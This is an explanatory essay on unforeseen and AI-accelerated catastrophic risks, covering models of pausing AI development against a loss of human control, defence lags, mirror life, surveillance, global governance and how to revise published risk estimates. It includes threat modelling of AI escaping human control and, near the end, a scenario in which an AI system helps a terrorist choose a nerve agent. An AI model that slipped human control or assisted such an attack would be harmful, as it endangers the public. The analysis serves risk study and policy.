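Faster progress brings benefits in every year that science is ahead of where it would have been, but it adds only one year of danger. If it also ended the time of perils a year earlier, there would be no extra year and so no cost. If the perils included extinction, the calculation would be far too optimistic, because it counts the people alive at the time but not the generations who would have followed.

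### Slowing down AI

*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state and transition risk to proposals for pacing AI. The catastrophe it models is an irreversible loss of human control. Keeping an AI model of a given ability in operation is a state risk, and training a stronger one is a transition risk, which Gan calls step hazard. Safety research builds up knowledge that reduces both risks.

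The numerical scenario covers the period from an AI that fully automates software engineering to one that outperforms the best human experts at virtually every cognitive task. At full speed, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75 per cent. Both figures are judgements from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan also cites surveys in which the median AI researcher put the chance of a bad outcome at only 5 to 10 per cent. The scenario is more useful for comparing policies than for estimating the danger.

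If safety research achieves nothing, slowing down raises the chance of catastrophe. Limiting capability research to 7.7 per cent of a laboratory's computing power extends the 18 months to 30 and raises that chance by 5.4 percentage points, because the world spends longer with each dangerous model. Requiring laboratories to use older models for their research raises it by 16.8 points, because this slows progress most near the end, when the models in operation are most dangerous.

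A complete pause can have the opposite effect. In the scenario, a 12-month pause at the start reduces the chance of catastrophe by 4.7 points, even if nobody learns anything about safety, because computing power keeps growing during the pause and the laboratory then passes through the later, more dangerous levels faster. A pause that begins after month 12.8 increases the risk, because the world spends the pause with a model that is already dangerous. The benefit of the early pause also depends on Gan's assumption that the transition risk of each step is the same at any speed. If ζ is greater than 1, the faster progress after the pause could cancel out the benefit.

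If safety research does work, the value of one more month of pause, measured as the reduction in *X*, is approximately

(protection gained in the month) × (hazard still ahead) − (hazard of waiting).

At the start of the scenario, a month of safety research at the usual level reduces all later hazard by about 8 per cent. The hazard still ahead is 1.386 and a month of waiting adds about 0.002, so the month reduces *X* by about 0.117. By month 16, another month of the same research would increase *X*. Moving the computing power for capability research into safety research for a year at the start would cut the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 15 per cent. That result depends heavily on the 8 per cent estimate, which Gan fitted to another of the AI Futures Project's judgements. Nobody has measured how much safety research reduces the risk.

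The same formula suggests that pausing is less useful against unforeseen risks than against a loss of control, which researchers can already study. Researchers can't design a specific protection against a danger nobody has thought of, so the first term may be small unless they use the time for measures that work against many dangers. But the hazard of waiting may be small too, if the technology that would create the danger doesn't exist yet.

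## Whether warning and defence can keep pace

A dangerous discovery is less of a threat if protection follows quickly. The **defence lag** is the time between when a dangerous capability appears and when there is adequate protection against it. During the lag, the capability is a state risk, because somebody could use it in any year. Whether faster discovery is safer therefore depends partly on whether AI shortens defence lags as much as it shortens the time between discoveries.

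### Ten discoveries and a queue

As an invented example, suppose people make ten dangerous discoveries, and each carries a 0.2 per cent risk of catastrophe a year until defenders have spent five years developing a protection. The total risk is 1 − e^(−*X*), where the summed hazard *X* is 0.002 times the number of years each vulnerability stays open, added up across all ten.

1. Over a century, one discovery arrives every ten years, and each vulnerability closes before the next one opens. That makes 10 × 5 = 50 open years, so *X* is 0.1 and the risk is 9.5 per cent.
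2. AI compresses the century into a decade, so one discovery arrives every year. If defensive work also becomes ten times as fast, each vulnerability stays open for six months. That makes 5 open years, and the risk is 1.0 per cent.
3. If defensive work still takes five years, but defenders can work on every open vulnerability at once, there are 50 open years again and the risk is 9.5 per cent.
4. If defenders can work on only one vulnerability at a time, a queue forms. The first stays open for five years. The second arrives after one year, waits four years for its turn and stays open for nine. Each later one waits four years longer than the one before, and the tenth stays open for 41 years. The total is 5 + 9 + 13 + … + 41 = 230 open years, so *X* is 0.46 and the risk is about 37 per cent.

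In the last case people make all the discoveries within a decade but need 50 years to finish the defences. More teams or quicker work would shorten the queue:

| Work needed for each defence | One team | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five years | 37% | 20% | 9.5% |
| Two years | 12% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| One year | 2.0% | 2.0% | 2.0% |

If a single team builds the defences, cutting the time for each one from five years to two still leaves the risk higher than it was in the slow century. The backlog disappears only when the team can finish one defence before the next danger arrives.

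The order of work also matters if some dangers are worse than others. Suppose the tenth discovery carries a risk of 2 per cent a year instead of 0.2. If a single team takes five years to develop each defence and handles discoveries in the order they arrive, the total risk is 70 per cent. If it instead starts on the tenth discovery as soon as it finishes its current job, the total risk is 43 per cent. But to do this the team has to know which danger is the worst, and it may not find out until somebody exploits it.

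The model overstates the risk by requiring a separate defence for each discovery. An air filter that removes most airborne pathogens would protect people even against some that nobody has thought of. The model also assumes that five years of work always produces a defence, which understates the risk because some vulnerabilities may never close.

### What AI can speed up

Vaccine design is already fast. Moderna settled on its Covid-19 vaccine design within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but the American regulator did not authorize the vaccine until December. Even if AI had designed it instantly, people would have received it only a few days sooner. AI could help more by designing a vaccine for a virus against which researchers don't already have a promising approach, or by designing one vaccine against a whole family of viruses before an outbreak.

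Software repair depends less on laboratories and factories, because an AI system can search code for a flaw, write a fix and test it on a computer. But the people who run the software still have to install the fix. In March 2017 Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows, and two months later the WannaCry worm used that flaw to spread through computers without the fix. Automatic updates shorten this delay, but hospitals and factories often have equipment that they can't update without stopping work.

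AI may also improve detection by looking for unusual patterns in medical records or in genetic sequences from wastewater. *Which Future?* (Nielsen, 2026) describes a more speculative idea from the biotechnology executive Hannu Rajaniemi for wearable devices that would detect pathogens around a person and adjust the person's immune system in response. Any such system would help only if enough people carried the sensors and somebody acted on the warnings.

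Other defences are slower. Nielsen observes that many threats require a response from the whole of society, which moves at the pace of institutions rather than technology. He gives the example of fire. Matches are still dangerous, and the United States limits the harm through measures such as better materials, building codes and alarms. It spent more than $300 billion a year on fire safety as of 2014. Most of this protection is in the buildings, which take years to construct or replace.

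Treaties can take longer still. Bostrom explains that governments need time to understand why an agreement is necessary, negotiate its terms and set up the institutions to carry it out. A single country can hold out for decades, and by the time it is ready to sign, another may have changed its mind. During the Cold War, both superpowers accepted that nuclear war could destroy them, and they could have saved over ten trillion dollars by disarming, but decades of effort produced only limited disarmament.

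The defence lag usually includes both research and practical work such as construction and negotiation. Suppose the model's five-year lag consists of two years of research and three years of construction and negotiation. If AI makes the research instantaneous, the lag falls to three years. With one team, the risk in the fast decade then falls from 37 per cent to 21 per cent, which is still more than twice the risk in the slow century.

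The queue is also a more realistic assumption for laws than for research. A company with enough computing power can run ten research projects at once, but a country has only one legislature, whose members can give serious attention to only a few difficult subjects a year. AI could draft their bills and help inspectors check that other countries are keeping their promises, but it could not make legislators come to trust those countries, or each other, ten times faster.

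### Mirror life

Mirror life is an unusually clear case of scientists warning of a dangerous discovery before anyone had made it. Thirty-eight scientists warned about mirror bacteria in a December 2024 article in *Science*. According to Nielsen, they included many of the researchers who had been working towards mirror life.

The scientists' evidence was indirect, since nobody has made a mirror bacterium. Immune systems recognize many invaders by cutting up their proteins and displaying the pieces, but the enzymes that cut proteins work poorly on mirror-image ones. The viruses that normally attack bacteria probably couldn't infect mirror bacteria. Mirror bacteria would have more trouble finding food, because many natural nutrients have the wrong handedness, but they could feed on nutrients that have no handedness. The scientists concluded that mirror bacteria might spread through people, animals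 and plants with little to stop them. They estimated that making one was at least ten years away.

A group of scientists asked other researchers not to create mirror bacteria, and funders not to support the work, unless strong evidence showed that it would be safe. Scientists met in Paris in June 2025 and in Manchester that September to discuss what limits to set, since many mirror-image molecules are harmless and some could be useful as medicines. Some scientists have voluntarily given up work towards mirror bacteria. Their decision helps because few others have the skills to continue that work, but it does not bind laboratories that disagree.

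Restraint was easier here than it will often be, because the work was at an early stage, few people were doing it, and nobody was yet making much money from it. Scientists could also infer the danger from ordinary biochemistry, whereas they would have had no such clue about easy nukes.

Faster discovery would shorten even a good warning. Suppose scientists recognize each danger when it is still ten years away at the normal pace of progress, and a defence takes five years to build. At that pace, the defence is ready five years before the danger arrives. If progress is ten times faster, the danger arrives after one year, and if the defence still takes five, the world is exposed for four years. At the hazard rate used earlier, ten such discoveries would carry a total risk of 7.7 per cent, even if defenders could work on all of them at once. In the slow century, they would carry none. The "at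 least ten years" given for mirror life is therefore not a safe margin if AI greatly accelerates biology.

A warning can also spread dangerous knowledge, as Szilard's would have in the easy-nukes story. The mirror-life scientists accepted that risk, which seems reasonable when most people who could do the work are likely to listen. The decision to warn would be much harder for a weapon that thousands of strangers could make from a short description.

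### Solving problems as they arise

People have handled most new technologies without any such warning, by noticing that a technology is causing harm and then changing the technology or the rules. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, calls this a "safety loop". It lets people enjoy the benefits of an invention while they learn to manage its dangers.

The loop works well when the harm is obvious and falls on the customer. Soon after the De Havilland Comet, the first commercial jet airliner, entered service in 1952, three broke up in the air. The manufacturer strengthened the cabin, and its competitors learned from the crashes. According to Nielsen, deaths per airline passenger have fallen about fiftyfold in 50 years.

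Markets do worse when the harm appears slowly or falls on other people. Early refrigerators used ammonia, which sometimes leaked and killed people. Manufacturers replaced it with chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were safer for the owner but damaged the ozone layer. Chemists warned of this in 1974, and in 1987 governments agreed on the Montreal Protocol to limit CFCs. It helped that DuPont, the largest maker, had spent more than a decade looking for substitutes and stood to profit from selling them. Nielsen wonders whether every country would have ratified the agreement if DuPont had fought it.

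The safety loop has therefore worked even against a hidden, worldwide danger. Nielsen gives a sceptic's version of the argument. To someone in 5000 BCE imagining a world where each person had a thousand times as much destructive power, widespread ruin would have seemed certain, but people also developed the rule of law, democracy and the separation of powers. Nielsen expects the same approach to keep working in the short term, even for powerful AI.

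He doubts that it will work for much longer. One reason is the speed of discovery. At ten times the normal pace, the 13 years between the CFC warning and the Montreal Protocol would contain 130 years' worth of discoveries. Another reason is that experts may not believe in a danger until it is real. Admiral William Leahy, Harry Truman's chief of staff and a former teacher of physics and chemistry, told Truman that the atomic bomb would never go off.

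Nielsen also expects markets to provide too little protection against what AI helps people discover. The dangers may stay hidden for years, and the victims may have no connection with the company that sold the AI system. A company that uses AI to design medicines will take credit for a successful drug, but is unlikely to accept responsibility if somebody else uses the same know-how to design a poison. Some companies may also have a financial reason to cast doubt on the danger. Nielsen has observed that the worse people believe a threat to be, the better they respond to it, so such doubt weakens the response.

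His argument is hard to test because he predicts that the present approach will look successful until it fails. Both he and his critics therefore expect the list of solved problems to grow in the meantime, which makes the list weak evidence against him. Engineers could learn from the Comet because a crash killed dozens of people, and others survived to improve the next aircraft. There would be no second attempt after a black ball, so people would have to act on a prediction. The ozone and mirror-life cases show that people sometimes do, at least when scientists can explain the mechanism in advance, which they cannot do for an unforeseen risk.

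### Putting the defence first

Responding after a danger appears may be too slow, so people could try to develop the protection first. Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* traces this idea to the followers of Mo Zi in ancient China, who tried to dissuade rulers from attacking other states and spread knowledge of defensive warfare in the hope of making aggression impractical. Bostrom named the idea "differential technological development" in a 2002 paper, according to Nielsen's *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024).

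Bostrom argues that the order of discoveries matters even if people will eventually invent everything possible. Ideally the protection comes before the danger, and if it can't, a shorter gap leaves less time for a disaster. If researchers in the fast decade with enough teams delayed each dangerous discovery by two years while work on its defence went ahead, the gap would fall from five years to three. The total risk would fall from 9.5 to 5.8 per cent, even though people would still make all ten discoveries.

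A more serious objection is that defensive research can create dangers. Somebody who wants to protect people from a pathogen may have to grow it, study it and train others to handle it. In 2001 letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States. The FBI later concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, an army biodefence researcher who had helped with the investigation. Nielsen also cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who complained that researchers planned to publish the genomes of animal viruses, ranked by how dangerous they might be to people. The researchers wanted to prevent pandemics, but the list could also help somebody start one.

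The best reply is to favour defences that don't require detailed knowledge of the attack. Bostrom's examples include monitoring for disease outbreaks, better public health services and air filters. These are also the defences most likely to work against an unforeseen pathogen. They would do nothing against a dangerous physics experiment, so protecting a society from unforeseen risks in general would require many different measures, and would still leave it exposed to some risks.

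Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed a related approach called defensive acceleration, or **d/acc**, in a 2023 essay. He wants people to speed up technologies that make defence easier than attack, such as air filtration, more secure software and better ways to check information. The *d* also stands for decentralization, as Buterin prefers protections that people can use without giving a government or company the power to decide what everyone else may do. Holding back dangerous research would usually require somebody with that power, so his approach puts less weight on it.

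The main objection is that some attacks may have no practical defence. Nielsen calls these "dominant" recipes for ruin. If there were a cheap way to create a large black hole on the Earth's surface, no shield would help, and people could survive only by never developing it. He considers that example implausible, but thinks self-replicating machines that are easy to make and hard to stop are a real possibility. An attacker also needs to find only one gap in defences that have to protect everyone.

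A supporter of d/acc can reply that many dangers are not of this kind, and that defences which now seem extravagant may become affordable. Nielsen repeats an observation, probably first made by the researcher Carl Shulman, that high-security laboratory space costs only a few times as much as ordinary property in San Francisco. Ordinary buildings would not need that level of security, and a society that had suffered several engineered pandemics could afford to make them much safer.

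This reply is persuasive for airborne diseases, but it raises a difficulty for decentralization. A filter in one office also protects people who would have caught the disease from its workers. Because the office's owner gets only part of the benefit, owners will install too few filters if left to decide for themselves. Fire codes solve the same problem by making protection compulsory. Such a rule is a modest use of central power, and enforcing it requires inspecting buildings rather than monitoring people.

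### Preventive policing

Bostrom thinks protections of this kind would leave many vulnerabilities open. If anyone could destroy a city with ordinary materials, and some people didn't care about being caught, neither safer buildings nor the threat of punishment would be enough. The police would have to stop attackers while they were still preparing.

Bostrom illustrates this with a "high-tech panopticon", in which everyone wears a device around the neck with cameras and microphones. AI systems interpret the recordings as they arrive and pass anything suspicious to a human officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that watching the whole world this way would cost about $140 per person a year, less than 1 per cent of world output. He presents the scheme as an example of what might be necessary, and does not conclude that anyone should build it.

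One objection is that such a system would give its operators almost unlimited power. A government could use it to find and arrest its opponents before they could organize. Even under a good government, people might stop saying anything unusual if they knew a machine was listening. Bostrom agrees that these objections are serious and deliberately leaves the overall judgement open.

Bostrom questions the natural compromise of waiting until a particular danger appears, because a reliable system would take years to build and the warning might come only hours or days before the first attack. Governments could instead build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off. Bostrom calls this "turnkey totalitarianism", and he quotes the writer Julian Sanchez's objection that people would find such a system hard to dismantle and that a later government could abuse it. But he adds that a careful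 project begun in calm conditions might prevent a worse one begun in a panic. In the "easy nukes" scenario, he thinks that after a few cities had been destroyed, the public might support imprisoning a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. If one person in a million were a plotter, that would mean about 800,000 innocent prisoners worldwide.

The earlier model gives a rough idea of how small the risk of tyranny would have to be for surveillance to be worthwhile. Suppose surveillance prevents every attack in the fast decade with one team of defenders, and governments dismantle it after 50 years, when the last defence is ready. The surveillance then removes a summed hazard of 0.46. If lasting tyranny is as bad as the catastrophe, surveillance is worthwhile only if its chance of leading to tyranny is below 0.46/50, or about 0.9 per cent a year. In the slow century, the limit is about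 0.1 per cent a year. A long queue of open vulnerabilities therefore makes the case for surveillance much stronger. But if governments never dismantle the system, the risk of tyranny continues after the danger that justified it has ended.

Better design might reduce the risk of abuse. Bostrom suggests requiring several independent parties to approve any use of the system and showing each official only the information needed for a decision. Nielsen calls the goal "provably beneficial surveillance" and gives the example of DNA synthesis, where companies already screen orders for known dangers. The SecureDNA collaboration has built a prototype that lets the screening service check an encrypted order without seeing what the customer wants to make. Researchers have also proposed keeping encrypted records of every order. If a new pathogen appeared, an outside authority could supply a key, much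 like a search warrant, to find out whether anyone had ordered its DNA.

Such a system protects customers better than an open archive, but it falls far short of watching everything a person does. Nielsen regards large-scale surveillance as a last resort and does not claim to know how to make it safe. He also points out that watchers have to understand what they see. A nineteenth-century general who visited the Manhattan Project would have realized from its size and secrecy that it was important, but he could not have known that the machines were separating uranium for a bomb. This is a serious limitation for unforeseen risks. The police know what to look for once an attack has revealed the method, but that is too late if the first attack is enough to devastate civilization.

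### Global governance

Even perfect policing within each country would not stop governments from attacking one another, which is the danger in the safe-first-strike scenario. Better surveillance could also make states more effective at war. Bostrom therefore argues that the world also needs an institution that could order every state to disarm and accept inspections.

Some vulnerabilities would require both policing and global governance. If a single person could start a pandemic that killed billions, one country that refused to watch its citizens would endanger all the others, even if it had a good reason, such as a constitutional right to privacy. Bostrom compares such a country to a failed state that shelters pirates. Taken this far, his argument implies that a country would lose the right to choose its own balance between freedom and safety.

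An institution strong enough to overrule any country could also become a tyranny that nobody could escape. People who live under a bad government today can compare it with others, and sometimes move. If a world government adopted a harmful ideology, there might be no other country left to show that a better system was possible. Bostrom replies that the institution would need power only over the few problems that could devastate civilization, and could leave countries free to disagree about everything else. That answers part of the objection, but the power to inspect any laboratory and disarm any state is enough to dominate the world, whatever the institution's charter allows.

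Bostrom notes that in theory one dominant superpower could serve the same purpose as global governance by imposing a solution in an emergency. This would avoid decades of negotiation, but other states would have good reason to resist its rise, and their resistance could start the kind of war that global governance is supposed to prevent.

Bostrom suggests starting with narrower measures in the fields where a black ball seems most likely. In biotechnology, governments could track important equipment, require suppliers to check their customers, protect whistleblowers and agree on common safety standards. These measures need far less power than a panopticon or a world government, and countries could adopt many of them within a few years. He warns that they would cover only some dangers and might work only for a time. For example, they would do little about a weapon made only from metal, glass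 and a battery.

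## Revising estimates of unforeseen risk for faster discovery

Faster discovery, a different direction of search and changes in defence all affect the catch-all estimate for unforeseen risks. To work out how much to revise that estimate, an analyst needs a starting figure, and very few people have published one.

### Published figures

| Entry | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Unforeseen" anthropogenic risks (2020) | Existential catastrophe | 100 years | About 1 in 30, or 3.3% |
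| "Unknown consequences" (2015) | Infinite impact | 100 years | 0.1% |
| "Unknown consequences" (2015) | Infinite threshold | 100 years | 5% |
| Total minus named risks in a forecasting tournament (2022) | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Until 2100 | About 1% |

The first figure, 1 in 30, comes from a table of personal estimates in Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* (2020). It covers anthropogenic (human-caused) risks that fit none of his other entries, and is about 33 times his figure for nuclear war. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord’s existential risk estimates* explains that a separate entry for "other" anthropogenic risks, at about 1 in 50, covers dystopias, nanotechnology, aliens, microbes from other planets and radical scientific experiments.

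Ord says that each of his estimates could easily be three times too high or too low, which for unforeseen risks gives a range of 1.1 to 10 per cent. *Some thoughts on Toby Ord's existential risk estimates* suggests that even this range may be too precise. In his 2024 talk *The Precipice Revisited*, Ord reviews how the risks from climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI have changed since the book. He does not review unforeseen risks, but he warns that rapid progress in biology "may open up new risks at a faster rate" and leave less time to respond.

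The figures for "unknown consequences" come from *12 Risks that threaten human civilisation* (Pamlin and Armstrong, 2015). They use "infinite impact" to mean, roughly, the end of civilization or of all human life. The "infinite threshold" is lower, and a disaster reaches it by leaving society and nature so unstable that an infinite impact could follow. They describe the figures as "best guesses by experts", useful for a preliminary order of magnitude.

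Pamlin and Armstrong's category is also broader than Ord's, because it includes speculative dangers that people have already imagined, such as a pollutant that makes everyone sterile or computer games so addictive that large populations die playing them. Yet their estimate of 0.1 per cent is about a thirtieth of Ord's. Different definitions of the outcome may explain part of the gap, but Pamlin and Armstrong also put nuclear war far lower than Ord does, at 0.005 per cent. Unlisted risks are 20 times as likely as nuclear war to cause the worst outcome on their figures and 33 times as likely on Ord's, so the two estimates are fairly close relative to nuclear war. This agreement is weak evidence, because Pamlin and Armstrong thank Ord, among others, for his help.

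### The gap in the forecasting tournament

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament took a more systematic approach. It brought together experts and superforecasters from June to October 2022, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* describes how participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them with others of their own type and revised them, and finally saw the other groups' arguments and could revise again. Most spent dozens of hours on it. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much in four months of discussion.

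The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the median expert forecast a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe by 2100 and a 6 per cent chance of extinction. The superforecasters' median for catastrophe was 9.05 per cent. By cause, their medians were 4 per cent for nuclear war, 2.13 per cent for AI, 1.8 per cent for pathogens and 0.05 per cent for other natural causes. These add up to 7.98 per cent, about 1.1 percentage points less than their median for catastrophe overall.

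The remainder can differ from the probability that the superforecasters assigned to unlisted risks, because the medians for separate dangers need not sum to the median total. Suppose three forecasters each worry about a different danger, give it 6 per cent and give the other two nothing. The median for every danger is zero and the median total is 6 per cent, which leaves a remainder of 6 per cent although nobody assigned any probability to unlisted risks. The remainder also includes familiar dangers that had no question of their own. Overlaps reduce it, since a pandemic started with AI's help might count under two headings.

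The gap for extinction is even harder to interpret. *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions* calculates that the typical forecast for extinction by AI was about 40 per cent of the typical forecast for extinction from any cause. The other 60 per cent can't all be unforeseen risk, because it includes nuclear war, natural disasters and pathogens. The main tournament asked no question about extinction by pathogens because, according to *Dispersion in the extinction risk predictions*, the funders feared that the discussion might spread dangerous information.

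A future tournament could avoid most of these problems by asking each participant directly to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from a cause not on the list. Until then, Ord's 1 in 30 is the clearest published figure for unforeseen risk, though it is one person's judgement.

### A formula for revising the figure

The revision starts by turning the probability into a cumulative hazard, *X*, which can be multiplied without ever giving a probability above 1. A probability *p* corresponds to *X* = −ln(1 − *p*), so 1 in 30 gives 0.034. The revised hazard is

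*X*(new) = *X*(old) × *R* × *S* × *D*

and the revised probability is 1 − e^(−*X*(new)). The three factors are:

- *R*, the progress now expected within the period, divided by the progress that the original estimate assumed.
- *S*, the selection multiplier for AI-directed search.
- *D*, the defence factor, or how many times as much hazard each dangerous discovery adds because protection arrives later or sooner than originally assumed.

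A factor of 1 means no change. Starting from 1 in 30, the results are:

| What changes | *R* × *S* × *D* | Risk over the century |
|---|---|---|
| The same progress happens sooner | 1 | 3.3% |
| Three centuries of progress happen within the century | 3 | 9.7% |
| The same, and each discovery adds twice the hazard | 3 × 2 | 18% |
| The same, but each discovery adds half the hazard | 3 × ½ | 5.0% |

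In the first row, AI might compress the century's progress into ten years, after which discovery stops. The risk over the century stays at 3.3 per cent, but all of it falls in the first decade, which would otherwise have had a risk of 0.3 per cent.

*R* covers the whole period, so it is usually much smaller than the peak rate multiplier. A decade at ten times the normal speed, followed by 90 years at normal speed, contains 190 years of progress. That makes *R* 1.9 and the risk 6.2 per cent. If the decade contained 300 years of progress, about what *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* projects in its conservative scenario, *R* would be 3.9 and the risk 12 per cent. If today's multiplier of at most 1.3 lasted a century, the risk would be at most 4.3 per cent.

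*D* could matter more than *R*. In the earlier example of ten dangerous discoveries within a decade, *D* would be 0.1 if defensive work also became ten times as fast, and 4.6 if a single team had to build the defences one after another. With *R* and *S* at 1, the risk would be 0.3 per cent in the first case and 14 per cent in the second. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* compares a fast decade with slow institutions to a century of normal technological change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

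### Why the multiplication can mislead

The formula treats every century's worth of progress as equally dangerous. *The Importance of Unknown Existential Risks* argues that technological progress has brought new existential risks and that worse ones may still be undiscovered, though its author is at most 50 per cent confident in the argument. If each century's worth of progress were twice as dangerous as the one before, three centuries' worth would carry 1 + 2 + 4 = 7 times the hazard of the first, and the risk would be 21 per cent instead of 9.7 per cent.

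Uncertainty about what the urn contains lowers the revised estimate. Suppose Ord's figure combines a 1 in 10 chance that a dangerous discovery is within reach at all with a 1 in 3 chance of catastrophe over the century if it is. Tripling the progress raises the chance of catastrophe in that case from 33 to 70 per cent, so the overall risk rises to 7.0 per cent. Multiplying the hazard by six gives 9.1 per cent, half of what the formula gives, and no amount of extra progress can take the risk above 10 per cent. The formula is exact only if the hazard is known with certainty, and nobody knows it that well. An analyst who can describe the possibilities separately should revise the risk for each one and then average the results.

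*Probing the Improbable* (2008) argues more generally that a scientific risk estimate holds only if its main argument is correct. If an analyst thinks the reasoning behind the 9.7 per cent estimate has an even chance of being right, and would otherwise keep the original 3.3 per cent, they should report the average, 6.5 per cent.

*Probing the Improbable* also suggests testing a theory against smaller, more common disasters. For unforeseen risks, these would be harms from technology that surprised people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that eight such surprises a century each kill at least 10,000 people, and that disasters ten times as large are a third as common. A disaster that kills at least a billion people is five tenfold steps larger, so the expected number per century is 8/3^5, or about 0.03. If disasters were half as common at each step, it would be 0.25, and if a quarter as common,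 about 0.008. The record of surprises could rule out some starting figures, but the estimate would still depend heavily on how far the pattern continues beyond the largest disasters so far.

### What the starting figure already includes

The most serious mistake would be to adjust an estimate for AI when the person who gave it had already done so. Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that unaligned AI would cause an existential catastrophe within the century. That would require an extremely capable AI system, so he must have thought the chance of someone building one was at least 1 in 10, and higher if he thought people might build one safely. This probably influenced his view of what else people might discover.

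If he gave equal chances to a century's worth of progress and three centuries' worth, his 3.3 per cent would be an average of 1.7 per cent for the slow case and 5.0 per cent for the fast one. Someone who has since become certain of the fast case should raise the estimate from 3.3 to 5.0 per cent. Raising it to 9.7 per cent would count the possibility of AI-driven progress twice.

The best way to tell whether a forecaster's original figure already includes AI is to ask for three numbers: the unforeseen risk if AI does not speed up discovery, the unforeseen risk if it does, and the chance that it does. If the average of the first two, weighted by that chance, matches the original figure, the figure already includes AI, and the answer for the fast case can be used without multiplying it by *R*. If the forecaster repeats the original figure for the case without a speed-up, the figure did not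 include AI and should be multiplied by the full *R* to get the risk for the fast case. A forecaster whose answers fit neither pattern probably had no definite amount of progress in mind.

Forecasts for several dates can help show whether a forecaster expected faster discovery when nobody can ask them. Someone who expects AI to speed up dangerous discoveries in the 2030s should expect the yearly hazard to rise then. The superforecasters' medians for total catastrophe were 0.85 per cent by 2030, 3.85 per cent by 2050 and 9.05 per cent by 2100. These imply a hazard of about 0.1 per cent a year until 2030, 0.15 per cent until 2050 and 0.1 per cent after that. They do not suggest that most superforecasters expected a dramatic acceleration, but nuclear war makes up much of the total and could hide a change in the much smaller hazard from unlisted risks.

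Pamlin and Armstrong write that "rapid technological development" and rising tensions can be expected to make unexpected events more damaging. They evidently assumed some continued progress in their figures but did not say how much, so *R* has no definite denominator. An analyst might then report two results, one assuming that the figure included AI and one assuming that it did not.

Defence can be counted twice in the same way. Ord's estimates already assume that humanity will take existential risk more seriously and respond to it. He thought the total, about 1 in 6, would be roughly twice as high if people carried on as usual. Setting *D* below 1 because governments will eventually respond to the danger would therefore count that response twice. A lower *D* needs a reason that Ord had not already taken into account, such as AI that makes vaccines much faster to develop than he expected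 in 2020.

### When a risk leaves the catch-all entry

Once somebody conceives of a previously unforeseen risk, the analyst should move its share of the hazard from the catch-all entry to a new or existing line. For example, the possibility that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere stopped being unforeseen in 1942, when Edward Teller thought of it. Bostrom's paper *Existential Risks* counts it as a real existential risk at the time of the first test, even though it was physically impossible, because risk depends on the probability given what people knew at the time.

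A risk should move out of the catch-all only when someone has described a mechanism, so that others can study how likely it is and prepare a specific defence. "Mirror bacteria might escape the immune system" describes a mechanism, but "AI might invent a terrible weapon" does not. How a forecaster defined the other categories determines whether the catch-all included mirror bacteria. A forecaster who had already counted every artificial organism under engineered pandemics should subtract nothing from the catch-all, while one who had counted only modified viruses there should subtract the risk from mirror bacteria.

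Suppose an analyst sets the catch-all hazard for unforeseen dangers at 0.034, then studies a newly conceived danger carefully and estimates it at 0.004. If the catch-all was meant to cover dangers of that sort, the analyst should subtract 0.004 from it, which leaves 0.030 there and the total unchanged. Leaving the catch-all at 0.034 would count the new danger twice. If the new danger is instead estimated at 0.05, more than the whole catch-all, the original estimate was too low and the total has to rise. The analyst should also hesitate to set the remaining catch-all to zero, because one unexpectedly large danger suggests there may be others.

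Ord distinguishes actions that change a risk from evidence about how large it always was. In his example of climate change, cuts in emissions lowered the risk, while better knowledge of how strongly the climate responds showed that extreme warming had been less likely than people feared. Naming a danger changes what people know. It does not by itself make the world more dangerous, and it makes the world safer only if people act on that knowledge.

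The catch-all category for unforeseen risks does not steadily shrink as people name more dangers, because new discoveries also make new dangers possible. If AI speeds up both invention and the study of its dangers, risks will enter and leave the category faster, and whether it grows or shrinks will depend on which rate is higher.

### Imagining scenarios before assigning probabilities

Some researchers want to make a deliberate effort to identify unknown risks. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) divides possible catastrophes into those people have observed, those they have imagined, and those that "God alone knows". Analysts can estimate probabilities only for the first two groups. If they consider only observed catastrophes, they fall into what Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem, the belief that the worst thing that has happened is the worst that can happen.

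Carpenter and colleagues take their model from American terrorism insurance. The government asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing 100 pounds of TNT and 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on 19 September 2023, in a light wind from the south-west. With that much detail, an insurer can work out which buildings it covers in the affected area and what the claims would cost.

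Their procedure for AI risks repeats a cycle:

1. One team writes a detailed story of a catastrophe, including who does what and which steps could have gone differently.
2. A separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much damage it would do. They also update their estimates as real events happen.
3. The first team combines the estimates into a revised figure for that type of risk, publishes it with the story, and starts on the next one.

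In one of their own examples, a terrorist uses an AI system to choose a nerve agent that is cheap to make, produces it in a school or company laboratory, and spreads it through New York subway cars during a winter rush hour, when nobody notices the gloves and mask. The underwriters can use the story to consider separate questions, such as whether the AI would comply and whether the attacker could make the chemical, and to see where somebody might have stopped the attack.

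Because the two groups are separate, the people who invent a story do not decide how plausible it is. *Probing the Improbable* recommends a similar division in risk assessment, with one team trying to estimate the danger objectively and another arguing that it is real. Carpenter and colleagues expect their method to correct excessive fear as well as complacency, because a story that needs many unlikely steps will get a low probability once somebody has to estimate it.

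Detail also makes the probability harder to estimate. The chance of a bomb at that exact corner and minute is practically zero, so the underwriters have to treat the story as an example of a wider class, such as radioactive bombs in large cities. The probability then depends on how wide they make the class. Vivid details can also make a story feel more likely, even though each added detail lowers its probability. The method is therefore more useful for estimating the damage from an event than its probability.

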